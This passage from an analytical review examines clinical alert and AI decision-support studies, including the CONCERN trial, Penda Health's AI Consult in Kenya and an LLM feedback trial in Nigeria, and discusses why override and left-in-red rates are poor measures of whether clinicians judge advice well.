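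Recent research on newer systems raises similar concerns, though much of it is opinion. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covered 48 studies that examined alerts, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects, such as extra work. Some staff had switched alarms off. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, a survey of 239 nurses at a Romanian hospital, alert fatigue was the factor most strongly associated with an intention to override AI alerts. The nurses answered all the questions at one time, so the survey cannot show that fatigue came before the intention, and it did not record what they did with real alerts.

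Users who expect little from alerts may not feel tired of them. One junior doctor in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported no fatigue because the hospital's alerts were not useful enough to rely on. A fatigue questionnaire could therefore show low fatigue on a ward where everyone ignores the alerts.

### Pop-ups get more responses than icons

Users must acknowledge an interruptive alert, usually a pop-up window, before they can continue, but they can ignore a passive one, such as an icon. Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues compared the two in a randomised trial at neurology clinics in Tennessee (*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, 2025). A statistical model estimated each patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days, and the system alerted the clinician if the risk was 2% or more. The clinician saw both a pop-up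 and an icon in half of the visits that triggered an alert, and only the icon in the other half.

| | Pop-up and icon (289 visits) | Icon only (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess the patient's risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes contain an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The pop-up was clearly more effective than the icon alone, but only about half of the clinicians who chose to assess the patient documented doing so. Some may have asked the questions without recording the answers, but counting clicks on "assess" still overstates the alert's demonstrated effect. The icon alone may have had no effect, since clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment for 8% of comparable patients a year earlier.

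No patient in either group had a recorded suicide attempt in the following 30 days, so the trial could not show whether the extra assessments prevented any. The trial lasted only six months, and the system raised an alert in 8% of visits. Clinicians who saw a pop-up for half their patients would probably respond less often.

### The CONCERN trial

A passive display did much better in a larger trial on hospital wards. CONCERN, the tool for which some nurses had changed how they wrote their notes, predicts deterioration from data such as how often nurses check a patient. It showed each patient's risk as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, the first screen staff saw when they logged in. The icon updated every hour, and anyone on the patient's team could double-click it to see what the score was based on. Staff did not have to acknowledge the icon, and the hospitals did not change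 their rules on when to call for help.

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, randomly assigned 74 wards and intensive care units to show the icon or not. The trial ran in two hospital groups in the north-eastern United States, for a year in each. The figures here are from the 2024 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

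| | With the icon | Without it | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 33,024 | 27,869 | |
| Deaths | 181 (0.55%) | 265 (0.95%) | Risk 36% lower (95% confidence interval 22% to 47%) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 (4.4%) | 1,578 (5.7%) | Risk 7.5% lower |
| Unplanned transfers to intensive care | 505 (1.5%) | 377 (1.4%) | Risk 25% higher |
| Average stay | 158 hours | 173 hours | 8.6% shorter |

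NEJM Journal Watch estimates that one death was avoided for every 250 patients. There was no clear difference in cardiac arrests or readmissions within 30 days. Transfers to intensive care rose, which suggests that staff acted on the icon by moving patients earlier.

The analysis counted a death only if it was the patient's first serious event, so a patient who was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and died there was not counted as a death. The icon group had more of these unexpected transfers, which could make its death rate look lower than it was. But after adjusting for group size, the icon group had about 58 more transfers and 133 fewer deaths. Even if every extra transfer had ended in death, those deaths would explain less than half of the difference.

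The trial's outcomes were events such as death, sepsis and transfer. They did not include what staff did after seeing a yellow or red icon, so the trial cannot show whether staff noticed most of the icons or looked at them less as the year went on. The tool also drew on nurses' concerns, so much of its benefit may have come from showing doctors what the nurses already suspected, which is different from giving nurses advice they cannot check.

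It is not clear why an icon worked here and not in the neurology clinics. Watching for deterioration is central to ward work, while a suicide assessment was an extra task in a visit about something else. The CONCERN icon also stayed visible to the whole team, so a doctor could act on it if the nurse was busy.

Earlier trials show that sending accurate alerts directly to staff is not enough to improve patient outcomes. In *A trial of a real-time Alert for clinical deterioration* (2013), 10.4% of patients flagged by a warning system died, compared with 1.2% of the others. Yet notifying a nurse about flagged patients did not change how many died or went to intensive care. In a later trial with 571 patients, *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts*, alerts went to a rapid response team instead. About 18% of patients went to intensive care whether or not the team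 saw the alerts.

A simple rule-based alert did better in Saudi Arabia, where 45 wards switched it on at randomly assigned times. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the alert went to both the nurse and the physician, who had training and were expected to acknowledge it. HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* reports that the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower with the alerts on. Training, shared responsibility and a clear next step may matter as much as the algorithm, although no trial here tested them separately.

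### Why the override rate is a poor criterion

Hospitals can easily calculate the override rate from their software logs, but like the overall acceptance rate, it combines responses to right and wrong advice. Here are three nurses who each receive the original tool's 114 alerts:

| | Right alerts followed | Wrong alerts overridden | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges every alert correctly | 16 of 16 | 98 of 98 | 86% |
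| Follows one alert in seven at random | 2 of 16 | 84 of 98 | 86% |
| Follows every alert | 16 of 16 | 0 of 98 | 0% |

The two nurses have the same override rate, even though the first makes no mistakes and the second is dangerous. A hospital that set a target override rate of, say, 50% would push the first nurse to act on alerts she knows are wrong.

An override can also be reasonable when the tool is right, for instance if the patient is already receiving antibiotics. Reviewers therefore have to decide whether the patient had the condition and whether the recommended action was still needed, and they should do so without knowing how the user responded. In the study of antibiotics for sinus infections, prescribers bypassed the pop-up 58 times. That count is much less informative than the finding that 47 of those cases ended in a prescription that was not the best one, mostly because of the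 length of treatment.

Reviewing every alert would take too long, but a random sample may contain few correct alerts. If 14% of alerts are correct, reviewers need to check about 700 to find 100 correct ones. They can reduce the work by first selecting patients who later developed the condition, then checking whether the tool had raised an alert and what the user did. They also need a sample of patients who did not develop the condition, to see how often users act on wrong alerts.

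Repeated alerts can also distort the response rate. The heart failure trial, which used alerts to ask doctors to enrol patients, raised 1,191 alerts about 145 eligible admissions. Doctors enrolled 23 patients, which is 2% of alerts but 16% of admissions. In *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support*, a redesigned prompt appeared more than three times as often as the old one. Users still clicked on it 0.67 times per patient, but clicks per alert fell from about 55% to 14%. An evaluator who looked only at clicks per alert might have wrongly diagnosed severe fatigue.

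Better measures would include:

- the share of patients with a right alert for whom staff took the recommended action, and how long it took them
- the share of patients with a wrong alert who received unnecessary tests or treatment
- how often staff checked patients about whom the tool was silent, compared with a period without the tool
- the number of alerts that each user received per shift, including those from other systems

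The hospital's orders and notes are better evidence of action than clicks on "accept", as the suicide-screening trial shows. It also helps to run the tool silently for a while and record what staff do for patients who would have triggered an alert, so that actions they would have taken anyway aren't credited to the alerts. The Saudi trial did this. Once staff could see the alerts, they were 30% more likely to order a blood test for lactate, a sign of severe illness, within 12 hours, and more than twice as likely to order intravenous fluids.

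*Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, published in October 2026, found that people in the same hospital may disagree about what makes an alert successful. Administrators judged an alert by whether it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations. Users wanted it to change treatment and improve outcomes. They also wanted it to have a high acceptance rate, which is the inverse of the override rate and flawed as a measure for the same reasons.

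### How long a study must run to detect fatigue

Studies disagree about whether alert fatigue develops over time, and how quickly. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (2012) tracked physicians' responses to alerts about potential clinical trial patients. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* reports that the 178 physicians responded to about 50% of alerts at first. The rate fell by 2.7% every two weeks, and was between 30% and 40% after 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues, by contrast, followed six new reminders for at least six months each and found no general decline.

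If responses fell at the rate in the clinical trial study, a short test would almost certainly miss the decline. The table shows how many alerts researchers would need at launch, and again at the later date, for an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

| Time since launch | Expected response rate | Alerts needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 47% | About 5,500 |
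| 12 weeks | 42% | About 680 |
| 26 weeks | 35% | About 170 |

The calculation behind these numbers treats every alert as independent, so researchers would need more alerts to allow for repeated responses by the same users. They would also need to count only right alerts towards these numbers, because a fall in responses to wrong ones may only mean that users have learned to recognise them. If a tool is right 14% of the time, researchers would need about 1,200 alerts in each period to get 170 right ones.

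Six months therefore seems a sensible minimum for testing a tool that raises alerts often, with measurements every month. A year would be better for a hospital where junior staff rotate or where infections vary with the season. Few studies do anything like this. *A systematic review of clinicians’ acceptance and use of clinical decision support* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2025) included 67 hospital studies, 28 of which took place in the first six months after launch. Very few of the 67 measured use more than once, and the reviewers excluded another 196 papers that did not report how long the system had been running.

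In a long study, users may respond to fewer alerts over time because they are tired of them, because the tool has become less accurate, or because they now act before the alert appears. In the antibiotic study, the pop-up appeared less often as the study went on, perhaps because prescribers had learned what it recommended. Researchers can separate these causes by tracking how many alerts appear, what share of them are correct, and how often staff act on the correct ones. If only the last figure falls, fatigue is the most likely explanation.

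## Clinical officers in Kenya: were alerts acted on, and did patients benefit?

Clinical officers at Penda Health, a private company that runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, have used a tool called AI Consult since February 2024. It sends an officer's notes, without the patient's name, to one of OpenAI's language models, which checks them for mistakes and gaps. Penda has since changed how the advice reaches officers, and researchers have recorded what officers did with it in thousands of real visits.

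### When officers had to ask for advice

At first, officers had to click a button in the patient's electronic record and choose the kind of feedback they wanted. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports that officers used this version in about 60% of visits, an undated internal figure. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) reports that officers used the tool in only 21.7% of visits, based on the logs of 258,106 visits between February and the start of October 2024.

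Both figures may be right. The lower one is an average over eight months in which use rose from 4% of visits to 47%. Penda kept this version until January 2025, so use may have reached 60% after the count ended. The count also seems to include dental, laboratory and ultrasound visits, in which hardly anyone used the tool. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) counted only clinical consultations and found that clinicians used the tool in 46.8% of them from July to September 2024. By September, use was above 60% at seven of the 16 clinics.

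Obong'o and colleagues also interviewed staff about when they used the tool. Officers tended to ask for advice on complex cases but not on familiar-looking ones. Any tool that gives advice only on request has this weakness, because an officer who has mistaken a serious illness for a familiar one has no reason to ask. Some officers also complained of slow internet connections and of advice that did not fit Kenya. The tool sometimes recommended drugs that were not available there, and it misidentified a local cough syrup as an antibiotic.

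Officers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to 31% of the tool's responses, and 99.5% of these ratings were thumbs-up. For Agweyu and colleagues' safety review, 30 Kenyan doctors read the records of 1,469 visits in which officers had asked for the most detailed feedback. The doctors, however, found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%) and judged that officers had at least partly followed it in 67 of these (58%). The officers' own notes contained a safety problem in 547 visits, and officers used the tool's advice to reduce the risk in only 118 of these (22%).

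Officers followed 58% of harmful advice and 22% of helpful advice, but the comparison is probably unfair to them. When the researchers audited the most serious cases of harmful advice, most involved omissions, such as the tool endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer who kept her wrong plan after the tool approved it seems to have followed harmful advice, although she changed nothing. Helpful advice counted as followed only if she changed something. Officers left their notes unchanged in 62% of all visits, which could explain much of the gap. Follow-up found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

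### Moving the advice into the background

Penda's second version, from January 2025, automatically checks the notes whenever an officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moves on to another. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. A green tick means it found no concerns. A yellow bell means a moderate concern, which the officer can open or ignore. A red alert is a pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but she can then leave her plan unchanged.

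In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, clinical officer Vyonne Njeri described a four-month-old with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold. A yellow box appeared with advice to check his heart because it was beating fast. She listened to it, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The earlier version of the tool gave advice only on request, so she would have had to ask for help with what she thought was a cold.

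Before and during the launch, Penda tested the tool with officers and changed it repeatedly, as a manufacturer does in formative testing. Penda had tried checking the notes when an officer sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take it back, so Penda moved the check to when the officer leaves each field. After this change, if a red alert about an earlier field appeared while an officer was typing, her click to acknowledge it counted as leaving the current field. The tool then checked her half-written notes and raised another red alert. Engineers fixed this by stopping these clicks from triggering a check.

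Penda also set the criteria for red alerts, mainly by giving the model written instructions and examples. Missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, always triggered one, because officers need them to choose tests and make a diagnosis. Early versions also raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. The missing details were reasonable to ask for, but recording them all would have required much longer histories than officers normally wrote, so Penda relaxed the criteria. Gaps in notes are so common that alerts about them can be right and still too numerous. This differs from the problem with sepsis alerts, which are mostly wrong because sepsis is rare.

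The green tick was a late addition. Without it, officers who saw no alert did not know whether the tool had finished, so they waited in case an alert was coming. Penda staff found only after the launch, when they watched officers at work in every clinic, that replies were coming too late to be useful. Too many officers were using the tool at once. Engineers rewrote the software and cut the average reply time to under three seconds.

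Some officers wrote up their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, so even an immediate alert came too late. A change to the screen could not fix this, so Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit.

### The 2025 rollout study

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics from 30 January to 18 April 2025. Korom and colleagues compared the two groups. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and several of its staff were among the authors. The reported total is 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579.

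A panel of 108 doctors from several countries rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The main results start in March, after officers had a month to get used to the tool.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22% to 41%) | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% (1% to 19%) | 28 |
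| Diagnosis | 16% (7% to 24%) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7% to 18%) | 14 |

These are relative reductions. Together with the last column, they imply that raters found diagnostic errors in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

The raters often disagreed about what counted as an error. Two doctors independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and their agreement on whether there was an error had a kappa of 0.22 to 0.29, depending on the type of error. Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. If raters find treatment errors in about half of all visits, two raters would agree 50% of the time by chance and about 61% of the time with a kappa of 0.22. Random disagreement would not normally create a difference between the groups, because the raters did not know which group each visit came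 from. But it makes the error rates doubtful, including the figure of almost half.

The raters also saw only the notes. By the end of the study, the typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. A rater may judge a diagnosis more favourably when the note records more evidence for it, even if an officer without the tool asked the same questions but did not write down the answers. When two of OpenAI's models rated the same kinds of error, their ratings showed reductions in treatment errors of 19% and 22%, larger than in the doctors' ratings. Korom and colleagues suggest that this may be an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Officers had been revising their notes to satisfy one language model's checks, which may have raised another model's ratings of those notes.

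Visits took longer with the tool (a median of 16.4 minutes versus 13.0). Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda reached only about 39% of patients to ask this. Whether patients went elsewhere for care was a misleading measure. Patients who had received medicines that raters judged inappropriate were less likely to go elsewhere than those who had received only appropriate ones (7.9% versus 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicines they wanted.

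Staff filed 12 safety reports during the rollout, and Penda's reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice had caused harm. One patient in each group died after the tool had generated red alerts. The patient in the group without access to the tool was a young adult with chest pain, and the officer could not see the alerts because the tool was running silently. The other was an infant with a fever, vomiting and low oxygen. The alerts recommended giving oxygen and checking the baby's breathing again, but it is unclear whether the officer saw them, because pop-ups did not appear reliably at that early stage and Penda was not yet recording acknowledgements.

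### "Left in red"

Penda measured whether officers acted on alerts by calculating the share of visits "left in red", meaning that the last signal in at least one category, such as diagnosis or treatment, was red. Suppose an officer prescribes an antibiotic for a cold and gets a red alert. If she removes the antibiotic, the tool checks the notes again and will probably return yellow or green. If she acknowledges the alert but changes nothing, the signal stays red.

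The tool also ran silently for officers who could not see its alerts, which gave Penda a baseline. At the start, both groups left about 35% to 40% of visits in red, so seeing the alerts was making little difference to what officers did.

From March, Penda worked to lower the left-in-red rate. Respected colleagues in each clinic coached officers and discussed real cases in which someone had acted on a red alert. Penda also sent each officer their own rate and showed how it ranked among their colleagues' rates. The rate fell to 20% in the group with the tool and stayed at 40% in the group without it. Some of the fall may have come from the faster replies and more reliable pop-ups that Penda introduced shortly before the coaching, and the study cannot separate their effect from that of the coaching and feedback.

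Officers using the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the first signal was red in any category fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, and stayed at 45% to 50% without it. Korom and colleagues see this as evidence that the tool taught officers to avoid common mistakes. They may be right, but officers could also have learned what to write to avoid a red alert.

The officers with the highest left-in-red rates got worse again towards the end, and some officers complained of alert fatigue. The coaching period lasted only seven weeks, so the study cannot show whether the other officers would have kept responding for six months or a year.

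### The randomized trial

A larger test of patients' health began four days after the rollout ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription and death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and Kenyan family doctors who did not know which group a patient was in decided which events counted as treatment failure.

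| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Death or hospital admission | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Correct decision on antibiotics for patients with a fever | 61 of 145 (42%) | 79 of 170 (46%) |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

The estimated odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). This result is compatible with a substantial benefit, no effect or slight harm. NPR described it as a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but the group with the tool had eight more failures than the other group.

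Adjusting for differences between clinics and between officers changed the direction of the result. The trial randomised officers, not patients, and some clinics contributed very unequal numbers to the two groups. Zimmerman had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If patients at clinics like Zimmerman were more likely to have a treatment failure whoever saw them, the raw totals would make the tool look worse than it was. Adjustment is the right method for a trial like this, and the estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics. But the benefit appears only after adjustment and could still be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that patients did better.

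The trial was also too small to detect a moderate benefit. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but few changes to primary care could be expected to halve the failure rate. Detecting a 23% relative fall from 2% would take about 39,000 patients, using the standard sample-size formula and the trial's own adjustment for patients who share an officer. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The paper's figure is more than 100,000 for modest differences in rare events such as death and hospital admission.

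Better decisions may also make little difference to many of these patients. Alastair Denniston, another author, points out in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many conditions in primary care get better by themselves. A child with a cold will usually recover whether or not the officer prescribes an unnecessary antibiotic. Penda's standards were already high, which left less to improve. Some officers in the comparison group may have used the tool during the rollout and kept what they learned, which would also have made the groups more alike.

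The trial did find better notes. Doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and officers with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis and 1.71 times the odds for their treatment plan. But the software let officers copy the tool's suggestions into the record, so some of the better plans may contain the model's words. The reviewers also could not see whether patients received the care described in the notes. The researchers found no clear improvement in particular decisions, such as whether to give an antibiotic for a fever or start treatment for high blood pressure, but these comparisons were often small. For example, only 59 patients received a malaria drug.

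### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

The trial's reviewers also examined 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice as definitely safe and appropriate in 49.4% of cases and mostly so in 42.4%. They considered 4% neutral and the remaining 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The reviewers thought only 28.4% of the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified.

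The counts in Agweyu and colleagues' diagram of these decisions show where officers and reviewers disagreed:

| What the officer did | Alerts | Decision justified, according to reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice fully | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed it partly | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Did not follow it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

Of the 716 decisions that reviewers found unjustified, 701 were failures to follow the advice fully. This is strong evidence of under-reliance, though in most of these cases officers followed some of the advice. Officers acted at least partly on 77% of red alerts but fully followed only 20%. These figures don't show whether officers left out the important part. For example, an officer who only adds a follow-up date has partly followed an alert that also recommended stopping an antibiotic.

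The reviewers may have been too strict. They worked from the records, which might not show that a drug was out of stock, that the patient could not pay for a test or that the officer had already examined the patient and ruled out the problem. The same panel judged both the advice and the response to it, so once it had found the advice appropriate, it may have seen any departure as a mistake. Advice can also be appropriate without being important enough to change a plan. Njeri told NPR that she finds the tool's recommendations helpful about half the time and that they are rarely wrong.

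The figures provide much less evidence about over-reliance. Reviewers objected to only 15 decisions to follow an alert fully, but they rated only 42 of the 1,000 alerts as unsafe or inappropriate, so officers had few chances to accept bad advice. The sample also contained only red alerts, so it could not show how often a green tick on a dangerous plan reassured the officer.

### Would more pressure have helped?

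The rollout included Penda's rankings and coaching, but the trial added no incentives or enforcement to make officers use the advice. Agweyu and colleagues left these out to test the tool under ordinary conditions, and they acknowledge that uneven use may have reduced its effect on patients. In the rollout, officers with the tool made only 4% fewer treatment errors in the month before the coaching, a difference that could be due to chance, and 13% fewer afterwards. The trial may therefore have tested something closer to the tool as it was before the coaching.

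Coaching would not necessarily have improved patients' health. The rollout showed no clear benefit for patients even with coaching, although it was not large enough to detect a small one. To test whether coaching helps patients, researchers would have to give all officers the tool and randomly assign only some of them to coaching. They would also need to check whether coached officers became better at judging alerts or only more likely to follow them.

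The left-in-red rate cannot distinguish the two. An officer's score improves whenever she clears a red signal, whether the alert was right or wrong. One officer complained that the tool flagged injections even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. An officer who gave in and prescribed tablets might turn the signal green and improve her ranking but leave the patient without effective treatment, while a colleague who kept the injection would have a worse score.

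Officers can also clear a red signal by adding to the notes without changing the patient's care. By the end of the rollout, the best-scoring tenth of officers left no visits in red. They may have corrected every real problem, but they would have scored the same if they had also obeyed every wrong alert.

The colours did carry some information. The table shows how often the doctors who rated the rollout's notes found an error, broken down by the tool's last signal for that part of the visit.

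| Last signal | Error in diagnosis | Error in treatment | Error in choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

Red signals about diagnosis and treatment were worth taking seriously, but signals about tests did not indicate whether the officer had made an error. When the last signal for diagnosis was red, the raters found no meaningful error in more than half of the visits, but all of those visits counted against the officer in Penda's score. A third of the treatment plans with a green signal contained an error, and none of these plans counted against the officer. The raters often disagreed, so these figures are rough.

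Pressing officers to follow more red alerts would probably do more good than harm on average, since about 92% of the alerts in the trial were sound. But if 35% of Penda's 400,000 annual visits produced one red alert each, and 4.2% of those alerts were unsafe or inappropriate, officers would see about 5,900 bad alerts a year. To protect against these, Penda could have doctors judge a sample of alerts before seeing what the officer did, then give officers credit for resisting bad alerts as well as for acting on right ones. The doctors would have to review about 2,400 red alerts to find 100 bad ones.

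## Community health workers in Nigeria: could they tell good advice from bad?

In a trial in Kano, a city in northern Nigeria, physicians examined the patients themselves before rating the health workers' plans, whereas the doctors who judged clinical officers' decisions in Kenya worked only from the records. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports how the health workers in Kano revised their plans after reading a language model's advice, and how well they chose which advice to follow.

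The workers were community health extension workers, who complete a three-year diploma and so have much more training than many community health workers. They usually work under a nurse or physician, but in understaffed public clinics they may be the main person treating patients.

### Two plans for each patient

The trial ran from January to May 2025 in two private clinics. The 21 workers each saw between 25 and 40 patients, for a total of 660 visits. Each visit had five steps:

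1. The worker questioned and examined the patient and wrote a plan. It could depend on test results, for example by prescribing a malaria drug only if a malaria test was positive.
2. The software sent the worker's notes to a language model, which replied with brief feedback. The worker could then revise the plan.
3. A physician examined the patient independently, wrote a separate plan and treated the patient.
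4. Research staff offered tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms, unless the physician had already ordered them.
5. That evening or the next day, the physician read the results and rated the worker's two plans without knowing which came after the feedback.

The trial used a September 2024 version of OpenAI's o1-mini, according to its registration (Abaluck and colleagues, 2026, *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*). The researchers instructed the model to give two or three short recommendations first and to suggest only tests that the clinic could do. They told the workers that the feedback might be wrong and to adopt only what they agreed with.

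Until 25 February, a software error always showed physicians the original plan first. The researchers discarded the physicians' ratings from that period, which left ratings for 491 of the 660 visits, but used all 660 visits for comparisons that did not depend on physicians' ratings. When physicians guessed which plan the worker had written with the model's help, they were right 58% of the time. Adjusting for their guesses barely changed the results.

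### Satisfied workers and unimpressed physicians

After reading the feedback, workers changed the diagnosis in 41% of plans, the tests in 33% and the prescriptions in 54%. In 95% of visits, they reported that the model had helped them provide better care. Of the 19 who answered a final survey, 17 said they trusted its advice. Workers reported a medical error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, but having to describe each error may have discouraged them from reporting it. In the final survey, 10 of 18 agreed that the advice had contained errors.

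The physicians found plenty to correct in the original plans, but the model's feedback made little difference:

| Problem, according to the physician | Original plans | Change after feedback (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Any error in treatment | 64% | −0.9 |
| Missing diagnosis | 43% | 0.0 |
| Missing medicine | 38% | −2.5 |
| Wrong or unnecessary medicine | 21% | +0.4 |
| Missing care instructions | 41% | −2.2 |
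| Risk of long-term harm | 9% | −0.9 |

Only the decreases in missing medicines and missing instructions were statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the change in any treatment error runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of about 2, so a large improvement is unlikely. After the feedback, physicians also judged more tests to be of no clinical use, about 10 per 100 patients compared with 8 before.

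The laboratory results allow a check that does not depend on the physicians' opinions. The table covers patients who had a test result and patients with no relevant symptoms, whom the researchers counted as not having the condition.

| | Malaria | Urinary tract infection | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 15 of 575 | 15 of 354 | 49 of 449 |
| Of these, tested under the original plan | 13 | 2 | 4 |
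| Tested under the revised plan | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Tested under the physician's plan | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Patients without the condition, tested under the original plan | 300 | 25 | 37 |
| Tested under the revised plan | 278 | 38 | 60 |
| Tested under the physician's plan | 129 | 11 | 16 |

The feedback led workers to drop 22 unnecessary malaria tests, which was useful in the dry season, when malaria is rare. But it also led them to add 36 tests for the other two conditions in patients who did not have them, and it helped them find only two more patients who had them.

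In the one lost malaria case, the worker acted wrongly on good advice. The model's advice was to make sure the malaria test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker removed the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug.

### How workers chose which advice to follow

Abaluck and colleagues used a later language model, GPT-5, to list the changes that the first model had recommended and compare them with the physician's plan. A recommendation counted as moving the worker's plan closer to the physician's if following it would reduce the differences between them, for instance by adding a drug the physician had prescribed, and further away if it would add a difference, such as a test the physician had not ordered. Some recommendations did neither, such as swapping one drug for another when the physician had prescribed neither drug. GPT-5 also judged which recommendations the workers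 had followed.

The model recommended an average of 3.76 changes per patient, and workers followed 1.27 of them, or 34%. Here are the results per 100 patients:

| Effect on the worker's plan | Recommended | Followed | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the physician's | 198 | 74 | 37% |
| Further from the physician's | 132 | 44 | 34% |
| Unclear | 45 | 9 | 19% |

The researchers describe the workers as slightly better than chance at choosing advice. Of the recommendations that workers followed, 58% moved the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 53% of all recommendations. The researchers do not formally define chance, but they imply a comparison with picking recommendations at random, which would also give about 53%.

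This gain came almost entirely from ignoring recommendations whose effect was unclear. Recommendations that moved the worker's plan further from the physician's made up 35% of those the model gave and 35% of those the workers followed. If workers had followed the same number at random, they would have made about 67 changes towards the physician's plan and 45 away from it per 100 patients. They made 74 and 44, so their judgement added about seven helpful changes and prevented almost no unhelpful ones.

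The difference between following 37% of helpful recommendations and 34% of unhelpful ones could itself be chance. Treating every recommendation as independent gives a 95% confidence interval from about zero to 8 percentage points, and the true interval is probably wider because each worker made many of the decisions. But workers did better with some kinds of advice than with others:

| Subject of the recommendation | Share followed if it moved the plan closer | Share followed if it moved the plan further away |
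|---|---|---|
| Medicines | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice to the patient | 34% | 11% |
| History and examination | 24% | 23% |

With medicines, the workers' ability to tell helpful advice from unhelpful (*d′*) was about 0.43, the same as the average across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed. With tests, it was about 0.08. One possible reason is that an extra test seems harmless, whereas a worker may know from experience that a drug is wrong for a patient. The overall figures look worse than those for medicines partly because workers mostly ignored suggestions about history and examination, 63% of which were helpful. They were much more willing to follow suggestions about tests, only 40% of which were helpful.

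Workers also left a lot of helpful advice unused. Per 100 patients, they made 30 more changes towards the physician's plan than away from it, and would have made 66 more if they had followed all the advice. This does not mean they should have followed all of it, because the count treats a missing antibiotic the same as a missing reminder to drink fluids.

Even if the health workers had judged all of the model's advice correctly, most of the differences between their choice of medicines and the physician's would have remained. On average, the original plan included 1.7 medicines that the physician had not prescribed and lacked 1.1 that the physician had. The model made only about 0.5 recommendations per patient that would have brought the medicines closer to the physician's.

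Incomplete notes explain a small part of this. The researchers gave the model the physician's description of each patient's symptoms and examination, together with the worker's original plan, and asked for new feedback. Its recommendations about tests improved, but those about medicines did not clearly change. It still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan further from the physician's.

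### Why reviewers of the notes saw an improvement

Three academic doctors with postgraduate training in family and community medicine also reviewed the plans for 59 patients, with two of them rating each patient's plans. They did not know which plan came after the feedback. They could read the physician's notes and the test results but never met the patients.

| Same 59 patients | Academic reviewers | Physicians who saw the patients |
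|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Change after feedback | −16 points | −4 points |
| Original plans with a risk of long-term harm | 20% | 47% |
| Change after feedback | −8 points | −7 points |
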